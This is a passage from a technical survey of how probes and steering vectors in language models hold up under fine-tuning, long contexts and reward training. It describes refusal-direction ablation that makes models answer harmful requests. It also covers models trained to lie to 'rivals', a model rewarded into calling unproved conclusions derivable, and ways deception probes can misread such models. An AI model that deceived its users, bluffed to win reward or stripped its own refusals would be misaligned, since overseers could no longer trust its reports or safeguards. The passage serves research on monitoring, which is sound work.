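| Llama, tasks and matched outputs | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |

In Mistral, training on tasks alone rotated the direction by 43°, and training with safety examples rotated it by 44°. But the first model answered 70% of harmful requests and the second 1%, so a developer couldn't tell from the angles alone which model had become less safe.

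Subtracting two averages always produces some direction, so ablation is needed to test whether the model uses that direction to refuse. After training with safety examples, Llama refused nearly every harmful test prompt, but removing its refusal direction stopped only 6% of those refusals, compared with 69% in the original model. The share had already fallen to 3% after the first task. Refusal in this model probably depends on several directions, or on other layers.

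For a developer, this means that a direction can work for detection but not for steering. Removing the new direction would no longer suppress refusals, but a probe along it might still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Mistral trained on tasks alone refused only 15% of the test prompts, so a rise of a few percentage points after ablation was enough to produce the figure of −29%. Ablation is also a limited test, since more than half of refusals remained after it even in the original Mistral.

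Conversely, a direction can stay nearly the same during training while its influence on behaviour changes. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) examines released OLMo checkpoints from successive stages of post-training. From supervised fine-tuning onwards, the refusal direction had a high cosine similarity with the final one, and the model refused nearly all the prompts. But ablating the direction reduced refusals much less at the supervised fine-tuning stage than at later ones.

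### Persona vectors as a measure of fine-tuning

Researchers can also keep a direction fixed and measure how far fine-tuning moves the model along it. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed this for personality traits in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method uses one set of system prompts to bring out a trait, such as sycophancy, and another to suppress it. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for the two sets of responses.

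To measure the effect of fine-tuning, a developer can run the same texts through the old and new models and average the change in activations:

b = average of φ′(t) − φ(t)

The dot product v̂·b, where v̂ is v scaled to length 1, measures how far the model has moved towards the trait. According to Lambert, the projection at the last token of a prompt also predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the reply, before the model starts writing it. Lambert adds that projections of training examples can flag those likely to shift the model's personality, including some that ordinary content filters miss.

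*Where is the Mind?* (2026) uses this idea to interpret emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Moving activations along an existing "evil" direction may fit the data more easily than learning the narrow behaviour. In the simplest case, fine-tuning adds the same vector b to every activation. If b = αv, this is mathematically identical to steering with v.

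In that simple case, fine-tuning would shift a probe's scores without changing their ranking, just as steering does. Real fine-tuning also changes the representations of different inputs in different ways, so a constant shift can explain only part of the damage.

The measurement assumes that v keeps its meaning while the model changes. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption over a much longer period. They computed vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Because a model that hasn't been trained as an assistant doesn't reliably follow system prompts, they described a character called Alex and asked the model to continue a story about what Alex would do.

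Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though humour developed much later than evil. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Part of this difference could be noise, because early models write poorly and yield few good examples. But neighbouring checkpoints had similar vectors throughout, which suggests that most of the change was real. The vectors changed fastest early in training.

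These early vectors could still steer the finished chat model, although later ones generally worked better. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine near zero, but a vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the final direction has 30% of its length along it. Increasing the steering strength can compensate for this smaller component.

A probe cannot compensate in this way. In the Gaussian example, a cosine of 0.3 would cut the separation between the two groups from 3 to 0.9 and the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.74. Successful steering with an old vector is therefore weak evidence that the vector still works as a detector, and it does not guarantee that v̂·b measures personality on the same scale before and after fine-tuning.

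### A detector for geometric drift

Recomputing directions requires labelled prompts for every property. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, proposes a check that needs no labels. It records a model's activations for a fixed set of texts and calculates the cosine distance between every pair. If D is the list of distances for the old model and D′ the list for the new one, the drift score is

1 − ρ(D, D′)

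where ρ is the rank correlation. The score is zero if the pairs keep the same order from most to least similar.

Across 23 pairs of base models and their instruction-tuned versions, the new score averaged 25.1%, compared with 12.9% for CKA, a widely used measure of similarity between representations. Raju concludes that the new score is nearly twice as sensitive. But the two measures use different scales, so a higher reading doesn't show that the new score is better at distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones.

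The evidence that the new score warns earlier than CKA has a similar weakness. When Raju gradually added noise to the representations of 26 text-embedding models, the new score crossed 5% before CKA did in 19 of them, and the two tied in the rest. But using the same threshold for both favours whichever gives higher readings. In a test across all thresholds, the two detected LoRA-style changes almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.990 and 0.987.

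The new score has a clearer advantage over Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. When accuracy had fallen by less than one percentage point, Procrustes gave a false alarm in about 40% of cases, compared with about 7% for the new score. CKA did as well as the new score by this measure.

The drift score can, however, miss changes that break a frozen probe. If an update only rotates the activations, the distances between them stay the same and the drift score is zero, but a probe whose signal has turned by 90° performs at chance. Raju describes the wider method as sensitive to rotation because one version compares distances calculated from separate halves of the activation's entries. That reason doesn't apply to the score for comparing two models, which, as the paper defines it, uses the complete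 activations.

Raju's validation tests would not have revealed the problem because they measured accuracy by cross-validation, which fits new classifiers to the altered activations. The tests show that the score rises as information is lost, but not whether it rises when an old probe no longer fits the activations.

For a particular probe, a developer could instead run stored, unlabelled texts through both versions of the model and compare the probe's scores, w·φ(t) and w·φ′(t). A rotation would usually lower the correlation between the two sets of scores, and a uniform shift would change the average score. Neither change proves that the probe has become less accurate, because the developer may have intended the update to change how the model represents those texts. But the developer could use the comparison to decide which probes to retest first with labelled examples.

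## Steering experiments across turns, context lengths and later training

A steering vector can fail in ways that a probe along the same direction cannot, because steering changes the model's activations, so a mistake can affect everything the model writes afterwards. If a probe scores a token wrongly, the model's later activations are unaffected.

### What a steered token leaves behind

Each attention layer stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value, in the attention cache so that the model does not have to recompute them whenever it adds a token. The layer compares the new token's query vector with the stored keys to compute an attention weight for each earlier token, and then averages the stored values using those weights.

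Suppose a developer adds αv to the activations of many tokens at one layer. The layers above compute those tokens' keys and values from the altered activations, and the altered versions stay in the cache. Leaving out normalisation and any change in where attention goes, a later token receives an extra push of

αsWv

from one attention head in the next layer. Here s is the share of the token's attention that goes to steered tokens, and W is the matrix that turns activations into the head's output. This comes on top of the αv that the developer adds to the token directly. If the developer steers only the model's replies, s starts at zero and rises as the replies fill the context. The extra push levels off because s cannot exceed 1.

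Steering can also affect later turns through the text the model wrote under steering. Even if the developer switched steering off and rebuilt the cache from that text, the steered reply would remain in the model's context, and a repetitive reply makes further repetition more likely.

The right steering strength can also change. Suppose the model replies well when its activations have a projection of 3 along v, and steering adds 2. A projection that starts at 1 ends up at 3. If the conversation has already moved the projection to 3, steering raises it to 5 and may garble the text. If the conversation has moved it to −2, steering only brings it to 0, which may be too little to change the reply.

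Finally, later layers may respond differently to the same push. Let y be the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". For a small push,

Δy ≈ α g(c)·v

where the gradient g(c) describes how y responds to a change in the activation in context c. If g(c) turns more than 90° away from v, the push has the opposite effect. A probe at the steered layer would not necessarily detect this, since the change is in how later layers use the direction.

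### Twenty turns of steering

A steering vector can keep producing its target behaviour while the surrounding text loses fluency. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, 2026) held 30 conversations of 20 turns with Qwen3 8B for each method they compared. Steering had to bring an unrelated concept, such as islands or the regulation of medicines, into every reply. The follow-up questions followed a fixed script, and the cache persisted across turns. A language model judged whether each reply contained the concept and whether it was at least somewhat fluent.

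| Method | On-concept, first → last three turns | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vector (difference of means) | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Contrastive covariance (new method) | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Linear-AcT (fitted maps at several layers) | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

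With the standard vector, the concept appeared about as often at the end as at the start, but the replies had become repetitive. With the system prompt, the text stayed fluent but increasingly left out the concept. A developer who checked only for the concept would miss the repetition, though they would notice the system prompt losing its effect.

The new method tries to remove whatever else a difference of means picks up, such as the topic or style of the examples. For each concept it computes a matrix S that records how far activations spread from a common centre in every direction. It then finds the leading eigenvectors of

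A = S(target) − r × average of S(other concepts)

These are the directions in which the target's activations vary widely and those of other concepts do not. The parameter r sets how heavily the other concepts count. The steering vector is the target's average displacement from the centre, projected onto these directions. To test this, Xenos and colleagues drew about 90% of their examples from one cluster of topics. The vector's cosine with the topic direction was 0.85 without the projection and 0.07 with it.

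A vector contaminated with a topic also pushes every token towards that topic, which might explain why the damage builds up. The 20-turn comparison does not establish this, because Xenos and colleagues chose each method's settings by its results on the first turn, where the standard vector already made a third of replies unreadable. A weaker push might have worked for longer, though with replies that expressed less of the concept. The new method's final lead over the system prompt, 80% to 71%, could be chance with about 90 replies each, but its lead over the standard vector is far too large to be.

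### Pushing only when needed

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares a fixed push with two methods that first check where a token falls along the steering direction. If its projection ρ is above a boundary m, they leave it alone. Otherwise one method moves it to a fixed target t, and the other reflects it across the boundary:

h + (t − ρ)v̂ or h + 2(m − ρ)v̂

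With m = 2 and t = 4, a token at 1 moves to 4 under the first rule and to 3 under the second. A token at 3 stays at 3, as it would with activation capping.

The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt to either hide its mistakes or dismiss users' feelings, and steered it towards honesty or compassion. An unsteered copy of the model played the user for 5 turns in each of 20 honesty scenarios and 10 turns in each of 40 emotional conversations. All three methods maintained the desired trait to the end, but with the fixed push, coherence declined over the emotional conversations. In both settings, the fixed push also made replies repeat more sentences and phrases from earlier turns than the other methods did. The reflecting method caused the least repetition.

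This is a milder version of what happened to the standard vector in Qwen, and it suggests that steering strength matters as well as direction. The conditional methods leave many tokens unedited, so they alter the cache less and may also give the model less repetitive text to imitate. The comparison does not separate these two benefits.

*DIAL* (2026) replaces the fixed boundary with a small trained network. For every token, the network chooses a direction u and a threshold τ, and the edit is

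h + max(τ − u·h, 0)u

followed by an optional rescaling towards the activation's original length. The network takes in the text of an instruction, the current activation and the 16 most recent edited activations. It can therefore reduce the next edit if the last few have already done enough. Because it chooses u anew for each token, it could in principle also follow a direction that turns with the context, which a fixed vector cannot do. Its memory covers only a few words, though, so information about earlier turns has to reach it through the current activation.

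### A direct test of the cache

Edits in the cache do not always build up. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered Qwen3 1.7B to shorten its reasoning on mathematics problems by discouraging paragraphs that begin with expressions of doubt such as "Wait" or "Hmm". The steering vector had the same norm as the activation but was applied only at paragraph breaks, which make up 3–5% of the tokens.

The effect did not fade within an answer. Without steering, 16% of the first five paragraphs and 47% of paragraphs 31 to 50 began with a doubt. With steering, between 0% and 0.5% did at every position. A random vector of the same length, added at the same places, made little difference. Vitenko also delayed steering by up to 1,024 tokens, and the model still wrote 44% to 52% fewer tokens than without steering, so the vector worked about as well when the model had already been reasoning for some time.

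To isolate the cache's effect, Vitenko ran 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model twice, with and without steering. The text was the same both times, so only the edits could cause a difference. Steering typically made the token right after a steered paragraph break about 800 times as likely. The edits could affect all other tokens only through the cache, and 99.1% of those tokens changed in probability by no more than 20%, while only 30 changed by more than a factor of 10.

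This does not contradict the collapse over 20 turns, because the standard vector in that experiment altered every generated token. Vitenko also cites work by Kang and colleagues in which steering every token made a model incoherent after a few turns. The share of steered tokens could plausibly explain the different results, but the experiments also differ in the model, vector and task. A cleaner test would keep those fixed and vary only how many tokens are steered.

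Steering had a lasting effect, but it lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems by 7 percentage points. The steered model also switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers, and the count of doubts, which includes only English words, would miss any expressed in Chinese. The test of whether the effect fades used mostly easier problems, but its count of doubts, which fell nearly to zero, may still have missed some checks that the model expressed in other ways.

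### Steering after a long input

A long text before the answer can weaken some kinds of steering. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to find values hidden in texts of up to 16,000 tokens while steering it to put its whole response in quotation marks. They focused on methods that alter attention rather than methods that add a vector to the residual stream.

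| Measure and method | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct formatting, query steering | 88.5% | 65.5% | 36.4% |
| Correct formatting, steering attention inputs | 89.6% | 74.9% | 65.8% |
| Correct formatting, corrected query steering | 84.6% | 79.8% | 71.6% |
| Correct retrieval, no steering | 100.0% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Correct retrieval, query steering | 99.5% | 89.1% | 72.6% |
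| Correct retrieval, steering attention inputs | 98.3% | 79.9% | 55.7% |
| Correct retrieval, corrected query steering | 99.8% | 95.0% | 88.2% |

Query steering, which adds a vector λr to each query, lost 59% of its formatting compliance between the shortest and longest texts. A query q gives the token with key k the score q·k/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. Steering changes that score by

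λ r·k/√d

Attention depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score has no effect. Query steering can therefore work only by moving attention from some tokens to others, possibly away from tokens the model needs.

The same shift reduces attention to the answer more in a longer text. Suppose the token with the answer has an attention score 10 points above that of every other token. Its share of the attention is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + n), where n is the number of other tokens. That is 96% for n = 1,000 and 58% for n = 16,000. If steering cuts the token's lead by one point, its share falls by 7 percentage points in the short text, to 89%, and by 24 points in the long one, to 34%.

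To correct for this, Luo and colleagues identified the key directions that distinguish the tokens receiving most of the attention from the rest, then removed those directions from r in the 20% of attention heads where steering disturbs attention most. This preserved much more of the model's retrieval and formatting at 16,000 tokens, which supports their explanation, although compliance still fell by 13 points. Another correction, which tried to stop steering from changing attention at all, also largely removed steering's effect on behaviour.

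These results come from one model and one formatting task. They are weak evidence about ordinary steering vectors, which change queries, keys, values and feed-forward outputs together. They are also compatible with Vitenko's finding that steering did not fade when it acted at occasional points in text the model itself was writing. Suppressing a habit at each paragraph break may also be easier than producing a format that depends on both the first and the last character of the response.

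### The same push with opposite effects

Steering more strongly can compensate for a direction that has partly rotated, but not for one whose effect has reversed. Lampinen and colleagues found such a reversal when they steered Gemma after the chakra conversation, but not after the one about consciousness. They fitted the direction at the token just before the answer, using general yes-or-no questions asked both in an empty context and after the opposite-day script.

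In an empty context, steering made Gemma more inclined to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras, as intended. After a conversation about chakras, the same steering made it more inclined to answer "No" to the same questions.

The truth probes had reversed on the topic of both conversations, so a reversed probe does not reliably predict that steering will reverse too. The comparison is imperfect because the probes read the answer token, while the steering acted one token earlier. A vector that passes a steering test in one long conversation also may not work in another.

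In the notation above, the chakra conversation made g(c)·v negative. A larger α would have made the error worse, and so would a rule that pushes whenever the projection falls below a boundary, because it pushes in the same direction. A developer could check for this reversal by applying a small push in each direction late in a conversation and seeing which way the answers move. The evidence comes from two conversations with one model, so how often reversals occur is unknown. The push also favoured "Yes" whether or not that was the correct answer, so it did not make the answers more accurate even where it worked as intended.

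### Edits built into the weights

Developers can also write a steering edit into the weights, which then applies without any intervention while the model runs. To remove a direction d of length 1, they change every matrix W that writes to the residual stream to

W′ = W − ddᵀW

After this change, the matrix's output has no component along d. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such edits survive later training. They removed or weakened the refusal direction in five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then fine-tuned all the weights. They used either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on general instructions or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the answers.

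| Model | Harmful requests refused, original | After the edit | After edit and SFT | After edit and RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| SOLAR, 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |

On average, the edit lost 69% of its effect under SFT and 2% under RLHF. Glass and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare the two training methods, because the data and settings differed. About 0.1% of the SFT examples were explicit refusals, which directly teach the model to undo the edit. The RLHF prompts included harmful requests, but only low scores for harmful answers pushed the model to refuse them.

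A second edit, which strengthened a direction for brief answers, supports the idea that the training data affects whether an edit lasts. Few of the SFT examples worked directly against brevity, and all three Llama models kept the edit's full effect. But Qwen lost 71% of the effect and SOLAR lost all of it, so having few directly opposing examples does not guarantee that an edit survives SFT.

Refusal returned even though the edit was still in place. To measure how much of the edit training had undone, Glass and colleagues compared how strongly the weights wrote along d at each stage:

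ρ = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

A value of 0 means the edit is intact, and 1 means the weights write along d as strongly as they did before the edit. The average was 0.4% and the maximum 0.79%, although a caption in the paper gives 1.5% for one example.

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose an early layer responds to a harmful request by writing 4d, and a later layer triggers a refusal when the dot product of its input with a = d + 0.5e exceeds 2, where d and e are perpendicular unit vectors. In the original model, the dot product is 4 and the model refuses. After the edit, the early layer writes nothing along d, so the dot product is 0 and the model complies. Fine-tuning can then make the early layer write 5e. The dot product rises to 2.5 and the model refuses again, but ρ is zero because the weights still write nothing along d. Gradient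 descent won't necessarily restore the old route if another one produces the right answer.

Glass and colleagues suggest that a model may recover in this way by using circuits it already has, since it learned to refuse long before the edit. Fine-tuning also wrote little along d, and what it did write followed a mostly new pattern, with an average cosine of 0.071 to the pattern that the edit had removed. This is consistent with Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's finding that removing Llama's refusal direction stopped few refusals after they trained it on safety examples. A developer therefore has to test the behaviour again to confirm that an edit still works, because inspecting the weights is not enough.

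### Using an old vector on a new model

A steering vector added while the model runs can keep most of its effect after fine-tuning. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data lowered its score on an honesty benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model with a vector from the original model raised the score to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the reflecting method, close to the 81.2% and 75.5% that the same methods reached on the original model.

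Steering can still work after a direction has rotated considerably, as it did with vectors from early in OLMo's pretraining. The result therefore doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the training did not rotate the honesty direction.

Steering vectors transfer less evenly when the two versions of a model differ more. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, one for each layer, with the model's weights frozen. It then moved the vectors between base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of the same model. A transfer score of 1 means the borrowed vectors helped as much as the model's own, and 0 means they did not help.

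| Model family | Base vectors in instruct model | Instruct vectors in base model | Math vectors in instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.74 | 0.28 | not available |

In all three families, vectors transferred better from the base model to the instruction-tuned one than in reverse. The first direction is more useful to a developer who wants to keep a vector through post-training. Still, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost nearly half the benefit, and vectors from its mathematical version made the instruction-tuned model worse.

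Some vectors may transfer between model versions because their effect is simple. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5 Math 7B, it mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's benefit. A preference for an opening word could carry over between versions even if their deeper representations had changed considerably.

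The best steering strength may differ between models even when the direction transfers. Vitenko used fitted linear maps to transfer the doubt-reducing vector from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to three larger ones, where it shortened answers by 30–35%. The best strength, relative to the length of the activation vector, was 1 in the original model, 0.75 in the two mid-sized models and 1.5 in the largest, 235-billion-parameter model. At a strength of 2, the largest model reached its token limit in 39% of attempts.

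## Controlled tasks with a known answer: lost signal or misread probe

Jayabahu shows that a truth probe trained on poorly chosen examples can score below chance on a model that has learned to lie, even when the truth remains easy to decode. A below-chance score is therefore not enough to conclude that the model hides the truth or no longer represents it. The evidence comes from a small game in which the experimenter always knows both the true answer and the answer the model should give.

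### A game with an ally and a rival

The system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers in a code that changes on every trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so a probe can't succeed by detecting a particular letter.

With the flag at 1 and that code, the labels for a trial are:

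| Label | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |
| Model's actual answer | depends on the model | depends on the model |

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B on this game with reinforcement learning. After each of three training runs, the model lied to rivals on every trial and told allies the truth at least 99.8% of the time. Jayabahu then fitted logistic probes to the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

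At the final layer, a probe fitted to the true bit on ally trials alone had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations. In four other reward-trained models that lied to rivals at least 99.6% of the time, the ally-only probe scored 0.000 to 0.056 and the mixed probe scored 1.000.

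### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two possible labels "perfect aliasing". A "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" fitted on these trials are the same probe, because the regression receives identical data in both cases.

On rival trials the labels are opposites. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the true bit is 1, and s₀ its score on one where the bit is 0. As a truth probe, it has an AUROC of P(s₁ > s₀). As a prescribed-answer probe, its positive examples are the trials where the bit is 0, so its AUROC is P(s₀ > s₁). Apart from ties, which count as half in both, exactly one of these inequalities holds for each pair. Therefore

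AUROC(truth) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1

The probe that scored 0.006 for truth scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The two scores sum to 1 because of the labels alone, so the sum is not evidence of what the model represents.

The ally trials also don't determine which label the probe will follow on rival trials. A simple model shows what might. Let t and a be the true bit and the prescribed answer, written as +1 or −1, and suppose that the activation is

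x = A t e + B a f

plus noise, where e and f are perpendicular directions of length 1, and A and B are the strengths of the two signals. On ally trials a = t, so the difference of means points along Ae + Bf. On rival trials a = −t, and the average score is

(Ae + Bf)·(A t e − B t f) = (A² − B²)t

The probe ranks rival trials correctly if the truth is a stronger signal than the prescribed answer, and backwards if it is weaker. The probe can reverse without the truth signal weakening if the signal for the prescribed answer grows past it.

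This explanation would fit how the scores changed with depth. In Gemma, the ally-fitted probe read the bit correctly in the middle layers and reversed only from about layer 26 of 42, where the model is closer to producing its answer. The mixed probe scored 1.000 from layer 4 onwards. Jayabahu did not measure A and B, so the explanation is only a possible one.

Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whose training went differently, did not show the reversal. They learned to tell allies the truth but to give every rival the same answer, whatever the bit was. Probes fitted on ally trials scored 0.815 for Llama and 0.969 for Mistral on rival trials. Both models lied to rivals about half the time, which looks like partial deception until the trials are split by the true bit. Llama's answers to rivals were always true when the bit was 1 and always false when it was 0.

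A probe can also work for most of training and then fail quickly. In three further training runs with Llama, the final-layer truth probe kept an AUROC of 1.000 until the model was lying to rivals at least 90% of the time. Its AUROC then collapsed as lying became nearly universal, while middle-layer probes stayed between 0.86 and 1.000.

### When frozen and refitted probes disagree

Refitting usually restores probes after a fine-tune, but refitting on aliased examples can make a probe fail where a frozen one would not. Jayabahu kept the weights of Llama 3.1 8B fixed and gave it 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Probes refitted on each wording's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single frozen probe fitted with one wording had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 on the other 14.

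The refitted and frozen probes disagreed most under the strictest wording, in which the model was told to apply the rule to every rival request without exception. Both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.

Two probes can disagree in this way even when their directions are only 12° apart. In the simple model with A = B = 1 and no noise, the directions e + 0.8f and e + 1.2f both separate the ally trials perfectly, so testing on more ally trials would never reveal the disagreement. On rival trials their scores are 0.2t and −0.2t, so the first ranks every pair correctly and the second ranks every pair backwards.

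A refitted probe is sometimes a better guide than a frozen one. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes, without refitting, to a version of the game in which the model had to work out the bit, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Comparing frozen and refitted probes is informative only if the refit includes examples on which the possible labels differ.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found that probes could predict whether Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B would output "True" or "False" under each of three kinds of instruction. The paper suggests that lying changes which word the model selects late in its processing but leaves its representation of the facts intact. But if a model obeys an instruction to lie, its output is the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts the output also predicts the truth once its labels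 are flipped. High accuracy under that instruction therefore can't show which of the two the model represents.

### Scores that move without reversing

In a different experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) fitted the probe before the model learned to bluff. In *Honesty Is a Race*, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to say whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. Training rewarded an unproved "derivable" whether or not it was true, but rewarded "underivable" only with a valid justification. With some reward values, the model came to call nearly everything derivable.

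In ten such runs on the easier version of the task, the frozen probe still had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But at its old threshold it classified 55–98% of the underivable problems as derivable, because their scores had moved past the cutoff. In one run it was 50.8% accurate, while a refitted probe was 97.5% accurate, so the two kinds of problem were clearly still distinguishable.

Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the model still represents the truth. They may be right, but the probe may instead have learned how strongly the model leaned towards answering "derivable", since the model's verdicts usually matched the truth before the training. The probe's scores would change in the same way if training increased that leaning on every problem, but less on the underivable ones. Testing the original probe on problems that the original model got wrong would help distinguish these explanations.

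### Limits of the game

The prompt states the secret bit, so the mixed probe may just be reading a retained copy of it. In another version, the model has to work out the bit. For example, the prompt might say that one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and define the bit by which queue is shorter. In this version, on a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But all three attempts to use reinforcement learning to produce a model that lied selectively about such a bit failed. Near-total deception together with a fully reversed probe was therefore seen only when the prompt stated the bit.

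The mixed probe also had about 700 training examples, twice as many as the ally-fitted one, and Jayabahu did not compare the two using equal amounts of data. The result shows that the bit was still linearly decodable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

Decoding the bit also doesn't show that the model uses it. Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma, at strengths up to 1.35 times their typical length, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In a Gemma model that had only been told to deceive, the ally-fitted direction changed the answers much more than the mixed one did, even though the ally-fitted probe predicted the truth less accurately.

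### Ordinary questions with overlapping labels

Outside the game, two labels rarely match on every example, but they can match often enough to mislead a probe. Yi-Long Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics and film questions several times each, then said in response to a separate prompt whether they believed their answers. The two labels could be told apart using the correct answers that a model rejected and the wrong answers that it endorsed.

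A probe built only from the difference between correct and wrong answers tended to rank endorsed wrong answers above rejected correct ones. It did so in all eight tests that moved it between mathematics and films, with AUROCs for this wrong ordering ranging from 0.567 to 0.874. Lu derives the same kind of condition as in the simple model above, where the stronger of the two signals determines the order.

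Lu then estimated separate directions for correctness and self-judgement. On the conflict cases in the other subject, the self-judgement direction scored 0.572 to 0.928 for its own label, but the correctness direction scored 0.167 to 0.441. The correctness direction was already below chance in seven of eight tests within a single subject, so the change of subject is not the main cause of its low scores. Lu selected questions with both right and wrong answers and confident judgements, so the results don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

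The definition of a lie can also determine whether a probe scores below chance. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be dishonest. They counted its true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe fitted to these labels scored about 0.28 on other kinds of truth, such as definitions and empirical facts. Reversing its labels would turn that into about 0.72, so the low score doesn't mean the probe had no information about factual truth.

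A probe fitted on all the datasets together performed well on each one. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence for a general truth direction that the narrower probes didn't capture. But their labels treat some true statements as lies, so that direction can't represent factual truth alone. It was also a poor steering vector, because pushing activations along it slightly reduced the model's confidence in correct answers, while directions fitted to a single kind of truth increased it.

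### Uncertainty probes on a new task

A model can still carry information after its task changes, even when a probe trained on the earlier task no longer detects it. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested probes that estimate how reliable a model's answers are. They trained more than 2,000 probes on question-answering and summarisation datasets, without changing the models' weights.

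Their measure discards answers in order of estimated unreliability and tracks the average quality of the rest. It then compares the area under that curve with the areas for a random and a perfect order:

(probe − random) / (perfect − random)

A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Training data for the probe | Middle-layer probe | Final-layer probe |
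|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Many other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The probability the model assigned to its own answer, which requires no probe, scored 0.57. A developer with no examples from the new task would have done better using that probability.

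Linear probes still worked when trained and tested on the same dataset, so the information had not disappeared. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the relationship between activations and correctness changes between tasks. This looks like a rotated signal, but each probe may instead have learned cues specific to its dataset. The tasks also differ in difficulty and answer length, which makes the cause harder to isolate.

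Probe scores also depended on the definition of correctness. For long answers to medical questions, a probe trained on GPT-5's judgements scored 0.69 against GPT-5's grades and −0.08 against an automatic measure of factual consistency on the same dataset. A developer who switched graders could mistake this difference for drift.

### Checks that separate the explanations

The test suggested at the start, on cases where a probe's target and its likely alternatives disagree, tells a developer more when repeated after a change. For a truth probe, the expected results are:

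| Test | Truth signal moved | Truth signal disappeared | Probe measured something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe on disagreement cases, before the change | follows the truth | follows the truth | follows the alternative |
| Original probe on the same cases, after the change | weakens or reverses | falls to about 0.5 | depends on the alternative |
| Probe refitted on disagreement cases and tested on new ones | recovers | stays near 0.5 | recovers if the truth is still decodable |

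A probe in the last column may have been wrong from the start, so its later scores are weak evidence of whether the truth signal moved or disappeared. A failed refit at one layer doesn't prove that the signal has disappeared.

Developers can estimate how many disagreement cases they have before fitting anything. Some deception probes learn to distinguish prompts that ask for honesty from prompts that ask for lies. If a model lies at a rate h under the first kind and d under the second, and there are equally many of each, the instruction and the model's actual honesty agree on a share

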